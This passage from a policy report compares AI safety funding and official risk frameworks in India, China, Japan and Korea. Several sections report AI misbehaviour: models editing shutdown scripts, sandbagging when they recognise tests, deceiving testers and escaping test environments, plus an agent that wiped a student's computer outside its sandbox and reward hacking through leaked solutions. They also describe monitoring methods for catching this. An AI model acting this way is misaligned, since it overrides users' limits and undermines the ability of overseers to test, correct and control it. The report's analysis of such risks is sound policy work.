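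Researchers have to fit their ideas to such a list. Suppose a team in Kanpur wants to know whether language models mislead the people who supervise them. None of the eight themes covers this, so the team would have to present its idea as, say, a tool for algorithm auditing, and compete with people who had planned one from the start. Only about one proposal in 250 succeeded, so a poor fit was probably enough to lose. It would be sensible for the team to propose an ordinary auditing tool and leave deception for later.

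The second call opened on 10 December 2024, less than eight weeks after IndiaAI announced the first winners. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that IndiaAI received over 400 proposals and chose five with the help of a multi-sector committee. Three of the five detect deepfakes, which were not among the first call's eight themes. The change probably came about because deepfakes were a political priority, since researchers' views of what is dangerous are unlikely to have changed that much between the two calls.

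A ministry can only steer researchers towards work that somebody is able to do. IIT Jodhpur won in both rounds, first with machine unlearning and then with deepfakes, because it had people who could work on each. Government bodies are also partners in some projects. The telecommunications department's engineering centre, TEC, is involved in three of the first eight, including a tool for assessing fairness, for which the department already had a standard. Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service is helping to build a detector for deepfakes and forged signatures. Both agencies have an obvious use for the results, but no Indian agency has a similar everyday need for research on models that resist shutdown.

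The winners then influence later research by training students, publishing tools that other teams build on, and gaining the experience that a committee looks for in the next round. The planned safety institute's partner system would reinforce this.

### The 13 projects

| Project | Institutions | Chosen | Family of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur | 2024 | Sociotechnical harm |
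| Synthetic data and other ways to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | 2024 | Sociotechnical harm |
| Bias in health care systems | NIT Raipur | 2024 | Sociotechnical harm |
| Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune (a defence institute), Mindgraph | 2024 | Reliability failures |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | 2024 | Sociotechnical harm |
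| Tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi, TEC | 2024 | Sociotechnical harm |
| ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms | Civic Data Labs | 2024 | Sociotechnical harm |
| Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | 2024 | Reliability failures |
| Saakshya, a deepfake detector | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | 2025 | Misuse |
| AI Vishleshak, for deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | 2025 | Misuse |
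| Real-time detection of faked voices | IIT Kharagpur | 2025 | Misuse |
| Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | 2025 | Sociotechnical harm |
| Anvil, for penetration testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | 2025 | AI security |

Seven projects deal with sociotechnical harm, three with misuse, two with reliability and one with AI security. None deals with loss of control.

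Four of these placements are judgement calls based on little more than a title. Unlearning can remove personal data from a model, but it can also remove instructions for making a weapon, which would put the project under misuse. Privacy-preserving methods also stop attackers from extracting training data, which is AI security. The Pune project could also go under security, and Track-LLM's risk assessment might cover almost any danger. Even if the unlearning and privacy projects both moved elsewhere, sociotechnical harm would still be the largest family, with five projects. Only Track-LLM could plausibly touch on loss of control, though its title doesn't suggest it.

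The projects only partly reflect what Indian researchers publish. India leads the world in papers on AI and cyber defence, yet only one project, Anvil, is clearly about security. This may be partly because interest in security could go to the mission's hackathon on preventing cybercrime, which drew 263 responses. Still, if the ministry had funded only the strengths of Indian AI research, it would probably have ended up with more security projects and fewer on fairness.

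### A fifth of one per cent

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) gives the budget for each part of the mission in crore, an Indian unit of ten million. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.4 million) out of 10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years:

20.46 ÷ 10,371.92 = 0.00197, or about 0.2%

Computing power gets 44% of the budget and start-up financing 19%. Overheads and contingency get 1%, five times as much as safety. The safety pillar averages less than $500,000 a year. The ministry's list doesn't include funding amounts for individual projects. If the 13 projects shared the whole pillar equally, each would get about 1.6 crore rupees ($190,000), but the pillar also has to pay for guidelines and self-assessment checklists.

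The 0.2% figure makes safety look more neglected than it is, because chips are expensive and a study of gender bias needs few of them. It is also based on planned budgets, not actual spending. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, finds that the mission spent only 19.24 crore rupees ($2.3 million) in 2024-25. The government cut its estimate for 2025-26 from 2,000 crore to 800 crore (about $90 million) and budgeted 1,000 crore for 2026-27. These figures don't list the safety pillar separately, so it is unclear how much of its money has reached researchers.

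Most of the mission's activity so far has been in subsidised computing. Over 85% of some 1,100 crore rupees in subsidies has gone to Indian generative models such as those of Sarvam and BharatGen. Takshashila Institution describes the subsidies as disbursed, but 1,100 crore is more than the mission's entire actual and estimated spending up to March 2026, so the total probably includes money promised but not yet paid. The institution thinks the mission's other pillars get little attention.

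India's larger science funds may not do much for safety research either. The Research, Development and Innovation scheme has 1 trillion rupees (about $11 billion) over six years and lists AI among its priorities, but it funds companies through low-interest loans or investments in start-ups. A company can repay a loan by selling a deepfake detector to banks, but it would find it much harder to make money from a proof that a certain training method leads models to hide their aims.

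### Chinese calls that name alignment

Chinese public funders have explicitly asked for work on alignment. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main funder of basic research, did so in *生成式人工智能基础研究*, a call on generative AI with a January 2024 deadline. One of its six topics was strategies for aligning the values and safety of large models. The NSFC planned six one-year projects of 500,000 yuan each (about $70,000), or 3 million yuan in total. If each topic got one project, alignment received a sixth of the funding.

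A larger call followed at the end of 2024, *数据科学与人工智能前沿探索*, on data science and the frontiers of AI. It offered 35 million yuan (about $4.8 million) for 10 to 15 projects over two years, and three of its 12 topics came under governance and safety:

- evaluating AI agents, including their security and privacy risks and attacks on them
- "intrinsic" safety and controllability, including weaknesses inside models, detection of abnormal behaviour, and watermarks to protect a model's copyright
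- identifying AI-generated content and aligning models with values, including red-teaming and fairness

The NSFC told applicants to name one of the 12 topics at the start of the proposal, and warned that it would reject proposals outside the guide. The topics are broad, so they leave researchers more room than India's themes did. The second topic, for example, could cover both a method for detecting abnormal behaviour, proposed by a team interested in loss of control, and work on protecting companies' models from copying. Funding under "controllability" therefore can't all be counted as spending on loss of control.

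If the three safety topics received a quarter of the 35 million yuan, they got about 8.75 million yuan, or $600,000 a year. That is close to India's yearly budget for its safety pillar, even though China spends far more on research. China's total spending on safety research is certainly higher, because universities and state laboratories also support safety researchers from their general budgets. No published total seems to exist.

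Other large programmes hardly mention safety. In its guide to a research plan on "interpretable and general" AI, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), NSFC names the poor robustness and interpretability of deep learning as problems to solve. It also wants the plan to support a dominant position for China in technological competition. *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), NYU Shanghai's notice to its researchers, lists the year's 11 topics, which include fusion reactors, quantum physics, pathology and aircraft engines. None mentions AI safety. The foundation planned to spend 22 to 30 million yuan ($3–4 million). One listed topic, how neural networks learn, could help people detect deception in models, but the foundation is paying mainly for better scientific tools.

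The central government's own AI programme has a similar emphasis. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), the application guide for the programme's first public round of 2026, lists six tasks. The first is to build agents that form scientific hypotheses and design experiments. Safety appears as a requirement that these agents run safely within a larger system.

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission issued its own call with Shanghai AI Laboratory, *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). The call could fund up to two projects on each of nine technical topics at 500,000 yuan per project, for a maximum of 9 million yuan ($1.2 million). The best project on each topic could get another million yuan. One topic, detecting AI-generated content, addresses a safety risk, and another is about tracing where a model's answers come from. Three others aim to make robots, models or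 agents more autonomous.

The list falls well short of Zhou Bowen's aim of equal progress in safety and capability, but it covers only what the laboratory wanted from outside teams. The laboratory's own staff also do a lot of safety research, for which no separate budget appears to be public. The city of Beijing helped pay for the *Global Index for AI Safety*, but no total for its spending on safety research appears to be public either.

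### Institutes with money, and amounts without a breakdown

Japan's largest visible sum is J-AISI's allocation in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which Koskinen puts at $56 million, or roughly 9 billion yen. That is more than twenty times the five-year budget of India's safety pillar. It is also almost $2 million for each of the institute's 30 or so staff, so most of it can't be meant for salaries. According to Koskinen, only the institute's industry partners can use the money. He gives no breakdown by topic, so it is unclear how much goes to testing models and how much to guides for companies.

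Japanese university researchers have other sources of funding. The education ministry supports work at the National Institute of Informatics on making generative models transparent and reliable, and JST, a science funding agency, has programmes on trustworthy AI. The titles suggest that reliability is the main priority. A researcher could study deceptive models under the heading of transparency, but nothing in the titles indicates that the funders have asked for this.

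Korea discloses even less about its funding. Yoo reports that in October 2025 Korea AISI's director said the institute's funding would rise sharply in 2026, but he gave no amount for 2025 or 2026. He said the institute would use the money to expand testing and to work more closely with groups such as the American company Scale AI. In its strategy for trustworthy AI, the science ministry has also promised research on explainable, fair and robust AI, which again favours reliability and sociotechnical harm.

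By contrast, Britain's safety institute, UK AISI, has a fund named for alignment. The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) when it announced its first 60 grants. Its backers include governments, companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and private donors.

| Country | Programme | Amount | Safety topics |
|---|---|---|---|
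| India | Safe and Trusted AI, five years from 2024 | 204.6 million rupees ($2.4 million) | Mostly fairness, privacy and deepfakes |
| China | NSFC, generative AI, 2024 | 3 million yuan ($420,000) | One topic in six |
| China | NSFC, data science and AI, 2025–26 | 35 million yuan ($4.8 million) | Three topics in 12 |
| China | Shanghai, large models, 2025–26 | Up to 9 million yuan ($1.2 million) in the first stage | One clear topic in nine |
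| Japan | J-AISI, fiscal 2025 supplement | About 9 billion yen ($56 million) | No breakdown |
| Japan | Education ministry and JST | No figure | Transparency, reliability, trustworthy AI |
| Korea | Korea AISI, 2025 and 2026 | Not disclosed | Testing; no breakdown |
| Britain | Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27 million ($36 million) | Alignment only |

The amounts in the table are not strictly comparable. J-AISI's is for an institution, the Chinese ones are for short projects, and the British one is for a fund open to applicants worldwide. Only the British fund is entirely for alignment, while the Asian programmes mix it with other subjects or leave it out.

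### Private donors

Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, is the charitable donor credited most often in safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, but only 120 of the 2,328 papers (about 5%) credit it. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute come next, credited in 10 and 8 papers. The search used a fixed list of organisations, so it could have missed an Asian donor not on the list.

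The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was hiring grantmakers with a background in China when the newsletter ChinaTalk published *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in 2026. ChinaTalk also credits the foundation with creating CSET, the source of the paper counts for the four countries. The same American donor has therefore funded some of the research and part of the effort to measure it.

No donor of this kind is visible in Japan, Korea, China or India. Donors in China gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) to scientific research in 2023, nearly a tenth of all donations there, according to estimates cited by EconoTimes, but the estimates don't show how much went to AI safety. Companies supplied over three quarters of all Chinese donations, and a company has little reason to pay for research that might delay its products. Nick Corvino writes in ChinaTalk that independent safety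 researchers in China have "basically no money".

Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit that wants to finance work in China must register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account the money then passes through. This favours established institutions, which have staff to handle the paperwork. Chinese public grants also favour established institutions and researchers. The NSFC doesn't let postdocs, graduate students or people without an employer lead projects in its two AI calls, so a young researcher with an unusual idea must first persuade a professor. Project leaders in the central AI programme need a doctorate or a senior title, and a project can involve up to ten institutions, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program* notice (2026).

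India's new National Research Foundation is designed to depend on private money. The government is to supply 14,000 crore of the foundation's 50,000 crore rupees (about $6 billion) over five years, and the rest is to come from companies, charities, international bodies and others. A donor could in principle pay for research there on loss of control of AI, but many more donors care about crops or cancer.

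In Japan, part of the obstacle is the time it takes to apply. Koskinen estimates that a Western grant takes 50 to 200 hours to obtain and usually lasts 6 to 12 months. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 applications this year and won only small amounts for hiring venues. Some researchers can't accept foreign grants at all for visa, tax or banking reasons, and Japan has had no organisation to pass the money on to them. He wants to set one up that could submit five applications for twenty people, instead of each person submitting five.

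He puts the shortfall for 2027 at $2.1 million, which is less than 4% of J-AISI's supplementary budget. He estimates that covering it would raise the number of full-time jobs in the community from 2.5 to 44. The cost is plausible because he calculates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs about $60,000 a year, including taxes and insurance, compared with at least $105,000 for an entry-level one in the United States, but it is harder to know whether 40 suitable people would take the jobs.

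Safety groups without donors have to find customers. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (November 2026), CMLKevin and Sun say their community of Chinese safety researchers plans to start by placing staff inside Chinese AI companies to find and repair flawed practice tasks. Developers train models on these tasks and score the results automatically, and a model sometimes learns to earn the score without doing the task. In a coding exercise, for example, it may find the finished solution in the file history. CMLKevin and Sun say that two thirds of the practice tasks released by the company Xiaomi had leaks of this kind.

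This is safety work because a model that learns to cheat in training may cheat elsewhere. It also improves the customer's product, which partly explains the companies' interest. CMLKevin and Sun have more ambitious plans for alignment research but have postponed them. They estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm, partly because managers want senior researchers to work on capabilities. The number may be growing, at least at the largest companies. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance.

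A donor can pay for research on a topic before any ministry has named it or any company wants it. That matters most when the results might be unwelcome, such as evidence that no known method reliably removes deception from a model. The drawback is that the research depends on the donor's taste. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in a topic, the next donor on the list, which is credited with a twelfth as many papers, could hardly take over. Nobody has shown that the 120 papers are on less fashionable subjects than the rest.

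### Money or belief?

Researchers might neglect loss of control because they don't believe in it, or because nobody pays them to study it. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers trained in Asia showed no sign of taking extinction less seriously than others did, so disbelief doesn't fully explain the neglect. In India, deepfake projects rose from none to three of five after a decision by the funder, and in China, CMLKevin and Sun put the topic that companies were asking for first.

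Japan comes closest to a natural experiment. Its volunteer groups include dozens of people who believe that AI could be catastrophic, so any shortage of work there must have another cause. Koskinen describes unfunded researchers leaving, as the funding explanation would predict. But members of Shiba AI Lab presented at leading conferences with almost no budget. People who care enough can start work on a topic without money, but few can keep doing it.

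The timing of Chinese research is the best evidence that funding alone doesn't explain which risks get studied. Concordia AI's monthly count of frontier safety papers more than doubled around the end of 2023. The NSFC's first six generative AI projects began only on 1 March 2024, too late and too small to account for the rise. Perhaps researchers took up the subject because ChatGPT gave them something new to study. Some may have used older grants. Ordinary NSFC grants let researchers propose their own topics, as do Japan's KAKENHI grants. If many Japanese professors had wanted to study loss of control, some could have applied for KAKENHI grants, though reviewers tend to favour subjects they know.

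J-AISI's priorities are also hard to explain by funding, since it has far more money than any of the volunteer groups but does little work on loss of control. Funding leads to research on a risk only when an organization has a mandate to study it or staff who want to.

Funding and belief are also hard to separate, because funders act on their own beliefs. Open Philanthropy paid for alignment research because the people who ran it thought the danger was real, and Indian officials chose deepfakes as a topic because they considered them urgent. Where research depends on project grants, the beliefs of the few people who write the calls for proposals probably matter more than those of the researchers who apply. Funding seems to determine how large a topic grows, but it is a weaker explanation of who takes it up first.

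IndiaAI received about 2,400 proposals in its two rounds and accepted 13. The rejected proposals could be used to test whether Indian researchers want to study deception and loss of control. If many were on these topics, researchers are interested but lack funding. If almost none were, either researchers weren't interested or the list of themes discouraged them from applying, and a call without themes would be needed to tell which.

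## Official risk lists and research plans compared

A call for proposals covers a few topics for a year or two. Governments describe AI risk more broadly in frameworks, national plans and laws. The comparison here covers six current texts:

- China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2026
- Japan's Second AI Basic Plan, from July 2026
- J-AISI's list of its partners' research projects, from September 2025
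- Korea AISI's description of its research areas
- the safety duties in Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026
- India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025

Each text gets one of three codes for each family of risk. "Omitted" means the text names no risk of that kind. "Named" means it names at least one but offers at most general advice. "Task" means it also gives somebody something specific to do about the risk, such as a research project, a test, a countermeasure or a legal duty.

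| Text | Sociotechnical harm | Reliability failures | AI security | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Framework 3.0 | Task | Task | Task | Task | Task |
| Japan: Second AI Basic Plan | Task | Task | Task | Task | Omitted |
| Japan: partner projects | Task | Task | Task | Task | Omitted |
| Korea: Korea AISI's research areas | Task | Task | Task | Task | Task |
| Korea: AI Basic Act's safety duties | Task | Task | Omitted | Task | Omitted |
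| India: AI Governance Guidelines | Task | Named | Named | Task | Named |

All six texts contain tasks on sociotechnical harm and misuse. They differ most on loss of control. Two contain tasks on it, one only mentions it, and the other three do not cover it.

### Four hard coding decisions

Most of these texts are not binding. In China Central Television's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called Framework 3.0 guidance rather than compulsory law, but said that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. The table counts voluntary measures as tasks because counting only legal duties would remove almost all of the tasks from it. A task still carries more weight for a company bound by the Korean act than for one reading the Indian guidelines.

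Korea's act raises a different problem because it imposes a binding duty without specifying the risks. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks over a system's whole life and to monitor safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. A developer might meet the duty by thoroughly studying bias and wrong answers without examining whether the model resists shutdown. Counting the duty as a task in every family would fill Korea's row without showing its priorities, so the act is marked "omitted" in families where it names no risk.

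The Japanese plan warns of agents that independently find weaknesses in computer systems, plan attacks and carry them out. Such an attack is misuse if a criminal started the agent, but loss of control if the agent attacked on its own initiative. The plan's tasks concern cyberattacks that "maliciously use AI", so they count here under misuse and AI security, though a more generous coder could also give Japan "named" for loss of control. TC260 has separate entries for people who order attacks in everyday language and for agents that break into systems to complete a legitimate task.

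India's guidelines list loss of control as a risk and recommend human oversight, but they don't assign anyone to test whether the oversight works. The recommendation is close to a task, and China's text has the higher code mainly because it is much more specific.

### Loss of control in three versions of China's framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European office that follows Chinese standards. The framework divided risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology, and application risks, which come from its use. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary, lists poor interpretability, bias and adversarial attacks among the inherent risks. The application risks covered networks, the physical world, people's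 thinking and ethics. The framework listed loss of control last among the ethical risks, as a future possibility.

Version 2.0 followed a year later. Wen says it put more emphasis on derivative risks (wider effects on areas such as employment and ethics) and added basic principles for trustworthy AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

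TC260 released the current version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen sees the attention to agents as the main change because their online actions now affect the physical world. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, their own headings for the first time. Nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages are an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

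Loss of control now appears in all three of TC260's risk classes. Under inherent risks, TC260 lists models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Under application risks, TC260 lists agents that launch cyberattacks in pursuit of an innocent goal. Under derivative risks, it includes the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether.

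The move from future ethics to present model faults matters for research because a team can reproduce a fault, such as a model editing its shutdown script, and try to fix it. TC260 also includes "preventing loss of control" in one of its five principles, where it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Elsewhere in the principles, it calls for research on shared criteria for dealing with catastrophic risks.

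In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to accelerate its own development as models learn and improve themselves, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could go beyond what people can predict and control. A year earlier, researchers with knowledge of China had described widespread scepticism there about such a scenario. However, TC260 calls only for attention and vigilance in the preface, and none of the framework's chapter or appendix headings refers to self-improvement.

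### Agents, attackers and a deleted computer

TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups:

- identity and permissions, as when an agent has more access than it needs or someone steals its credentials
- reasoning and planning, as when it misunderstands its user or an attacker changes its goal
- tools, as when an attacker tampers with a plug-in the agent relies on
- memory, as when the agent stores false information or someone steals what it has stored

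Attackers appear in all four groups, consistent with the preference for security problems shown by counts of Chinese papers. But agents also do damage without an attacker. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports an example that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, gave at a national computing conference in October. A student asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data.

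A speaker at the same conference proposed four limits. An AI system could plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goal, improve itself but not approve its own changes, use resources but not acquire more, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. The limit on self-improvement would address the worry in TC260's preface by requiring a person to approve each new version. Such rules would be harder to enforce than to propose. Wei Tao, the chief security officer of Ant Group, pointed out that agents work mainly in natural language, which is ambiguous, so it is difficult to define boundaries exactly.

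### CAICT's order of priorities

Framework 3.0 covers so many risks that it does little to help a research manager choose between them. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tried to rank risks in a November 2025 report, which Jeffrey Ding features in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. According to *AI Safety in China*, CAICT weighed the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave high priority to risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control of AGI got medium-to-low priority because, although it would be extremely severe, CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

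This is a defensible way for a ministry to set priorities, but it suits research less well. If a danger is ten years away and a safeguard will take eight years to develop, work on the safeguard has to start while the danger still looks remote, and CAICT's method gives such dangers lower priority.

The ranking could also change quickly. CAICT was judging AGI, but the incidents in TC260's box involve existing models. If CAICT counted those incidents as early forms of loss of control, the risk would move towards the top under its own criteria, because it would be both severe and present in current systems. TC260 grades risks by the setting in which AI operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, so greater capability would normally mean a higher grade and stronger countermeasures. CAICT's report came out almost ten months before Framework 3.0, so the differences between them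 may be due to timing as much as opinion.

CAICT's next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, came out in January 2026 and focuses on what companies can do. It describes models that refused shutdown or behaved better when they recognised a test. It also suggests ways to catch this behaviour, such as setting traps in ordinary-looking tasks and monitoring a model's written reasoning. Every organisation it cites for these methods is Western, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI, but it cites Chinese groups including Tsinghua, Ant Group and Tencent for cleaning training data and finding software flaws. Chinese researchers do study deceptive agents, so the difference probably reflects what CAICT regards as established industrial practice in China.

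### Japan: a ministry for every task

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) aims mainly to get more people and organisations to use AI. The government wants Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It replaced its first plan after about six months because AI agents had developed so fast. The second plan divides the new risks into technical risks, such as a chain of malfunctions that causes a large failure; social risks, such as lost jobs and unclear responsibility; and national security risks, such as autonomous cyberattacks.

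The Japanese document is especially useful as evidence because it lists the responsible ministries in brackets after each task. The National Police Agency leads on fraud, cyberattacks and terrorism that involve AI, including terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The internal affairs ministry leads on technology for recognising AI-generated disinformation. The Cabinet Office is to study which jobs AI could replace and which it could complement. J-AISI is to evaluate how good models are at cyberattack and defence.

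None of the plan's governance tasks is specifically about people losing control of an AI system, but some would help with that risk. The government wants J-AISI to develop ways to evaluate models, trace what they did and restrain them with guardrails, and an institute with those skills could also test whether a model evades oversight. The gap is therefore partly in J-AISI's instructions, which allow its managers to study evasion but don't require them to.

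J-AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) is closer to actual research. It describes 20 projects at AIST, the communications institute NICT, NII, RIKEN and IPA. Sorted by main subject, they divide as follows:

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability failures | 6 | Quality guidelines; checking a model's answers against the web |
| Misuse | 5 | Questions that need a careful answer; automated attacks on safeguards |
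| Sociotechnical harm | 3 | Data on disinformation; teaching people to make less biased decisions |
| AI security | 2 | Altered inputs that fool a model; a survey of security trends |
| Loss of control | 0 | None |
| No particular risk | 4 | Japanese training data; digital skills |

The sorting is rough. For example, AIST's work on general evaluation methods could fit several families, and attacks on safeguards could count as AI security. But none of the projects could reasonably be sorted under loss of control.

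The list also makes Japanese safety research look larger than it is. One of NICT's projects supplies Japanese text to companies that train language models. The text may well improve Japanese models, but NICT notes that it has not removed discriminatory expressions from its largest dataset. Another NICT project, on training models without pooling private data, belongs to a consortium announced in August 2023, months before J-AISI existed. The list is therefore partly a record of what the institutes were already doing, and is weak evidence of what J-AISI would have chosen.

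### Korea: a broad promise and a narrow law

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* page divides the institute's work into two parts. The first covers present problems: bias, explainability, defence against cyberattacks and deepfake detection. The second covers future risks from general-purpose AI and includes alignment research, "strategies for coexistence", protective mechanisms for later systems and exploratory work on the effects of new capabilities.

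The table codes loss of control as having a task on the page, although the phrase doesn't appear there, because the page lists alignment, the main technical approach to preventing it. The page gives no project names, deadlines or staff numbers, so the code is based only on stated plans. The institute's six technical evaluators can hardly cover every area listed, and their known tests suggest that they have put misuse ahead of long-term alignment.

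The AI Basic Act is more specific about present harms. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic artificial images, sound and video. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as medical devices, hiring, loans and nuclear facilities. The operator of a hiring tool, for instance, must have a plan for managing risks, explain the tool's results as far as technically possible, have people supervise it and keep records. Human supervision is mainly useful for catching errors and unfair decisions, though it could also help if a system started to ignore instructions.

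The largest fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Even with such mild penalties, the act gives Korean companies a reason to pay for research on explanation, labelling and supervision. The duty in Article 32 could also give them a reason to pay for research on loss of control if the ministry told developers to include it among the risks they assess.

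### India: evidence of harm first

India's guidelines list six kinds of risk: malicious use, discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. NITI Aayog's 2021 principles left out loss of control. Malicious use includes deepfakes and the poisoning of training data. Systemic risks include dependence on a few suppliers and disruption by geopolitical conflict, which are natural concerns for a country that imports its most capable models.

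The guidelines' most specific recommendations concern harms that Indians already experience. They include standards for showing where images and videos come from, ways for people to complain about harm, and a national database of AI incidents. The guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI law, and give the planned safety institute a central role in research and testing.

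The ministry also wants a risk assessment framework for India based on evidence of actual harm. This would correct a weakness of imported lists, since an American list is unlikely to include a loan model that penalises Dalit surnames. But it would have much the same effect as CAICT's ranking, because even a serious danger would have little evidence behind it if it had not yet hurt anyone in India. The database could reduce this problem if it also recorded incidents abroad and near misses, such as an agent that broke out of a test but did no damage.

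### What nobody assigns, and what only one country lists

The clearest gap shared by all four countries is self-improving AI, which none of them has made a specific task. TC260 raises it as a concern in a preface, while Japan's Cabinet Office mentions "AI creating AI" only as an example of technical progress. Korea AISI doesn't mention it, though its exploratory research could include it, and India's list of risks has no entry for it. One reason may be that American companies do the leading work on automating AI research, so a ministry in Delhi or Tokyo has no obvious laboratory to inspect. Universities could still study how to measure, from outside those companies, how much automation speeds up AI research.

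None of the four countries explicitly requires work on loss of control. China and Korea include tasks on it only in voluntary guidance and a research programme, and Korea's binding law lets developers decide whether to address it.

Some entries appear in only one country's documents. Only TC260 lists the risk that models deliberately do badly on tests, which would leave regulators unable to rely on tests for the other risks on its list. TC260 is also the only one to describe the dangers of robots in detail, from misread sensors to failures that spread through a group of machines. The Japanese plan has many tasks for promoting robots, but its governance section includes no risk specific to them. This is surprising because Japan hopes to lead the field, although AIST does work on standards for the functional safety of AI. Korea AISI is the only public institute in the comparison that promises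 alignment research, and only Japan's plan orders a study of AI's effect on jobs.

TC260's list of safety risks also includes the possibility that foreign countries could use export controls to cut off chips and software. This risk fits none of the five families because the harm comes from not having AI. Counting research on domestic chips as AI safety research just because the list includes this risk would be a mistake.

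### Do these texts predict research?

Official risk lists predict research best when a named team has to produce something. In August 2024, IPA registered data quality as one of its projects with J-AISI. It published a guidebook in March 2025, then planned to revise it and test it in three fields through a working group. IPA might have written the guidebook anyway, because the subject suits it so well, but anyone who read the list in 2024 would have correctly predicted what IPA did next. The winners of India's first round of safety funding matched the ministry's themes even more closely.

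Naming a risk without setting a continuing task predicts much less about what gets studied. In April 2024, CAICT's safety benchmark included a model's "appeal for power" and its "inclination for anti-humanity", both related to loss of control. ChinAI found that by the May 2025 update, CAICT was reporting only on facts invented by models. Invented facts are easier to score, because a tester can compare an answer with a reference, and companies want to know about them. It is much harder to decide whether a model that writes about seizing power would ever try to do so. CAICT may have continued the other tests, but other researchers could not build on unpublished results.

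The same gap exists for AI security, even though its risks are familiar and politically welcome and Chinese research on them is comparatively strong. TC260 lists poisoned data and hidden back doors in software components as risks. In China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that regular professional tests for both were still missing, as were tests of guardrails.

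Research also influences the lists. Chinese teams were publishing on agents early in 2026, months before TC260 devoted an appendix to them. At the October conference, Hu Xia of Shanghai AI Laboratory divided the risks of agents into faults inside the system and harm from its misuse, much as TC260 does. He may have taken this division from the framework, but it is just as likely that he and TC260 both drew on ideas already common among Chinese researchers. On agents, then, Framework 3.0 partly records research already under way. Official influence would be easier to see if Chinese teams now took up self-improvement, which the preface raises and far fewer of them seem to have studied.

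## Safety tests and benchmarks: what is measured

Testers usually assess AI systems for these risks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare systems. All four countries have benchmarks for bias or harmful answers. Tests for loss of control are rarer, and most of them are Chinese.

### How a safety benchmark is built

People who build a safety test first choose the harms, then write prompts that could bring them out, then decide how to score the answers. Suppose a team in Osaka wants to know whether chatbots help with fraud. It could write 200 requests a fraudster might make and count how many each model refuses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the team also needs harmless questions, such as one from a pensioner who wants to recognise a scam. Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer. For longer answers,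 the team has to pay people to read them or have a second AI model score them, which is cheaper but makes mistakes.

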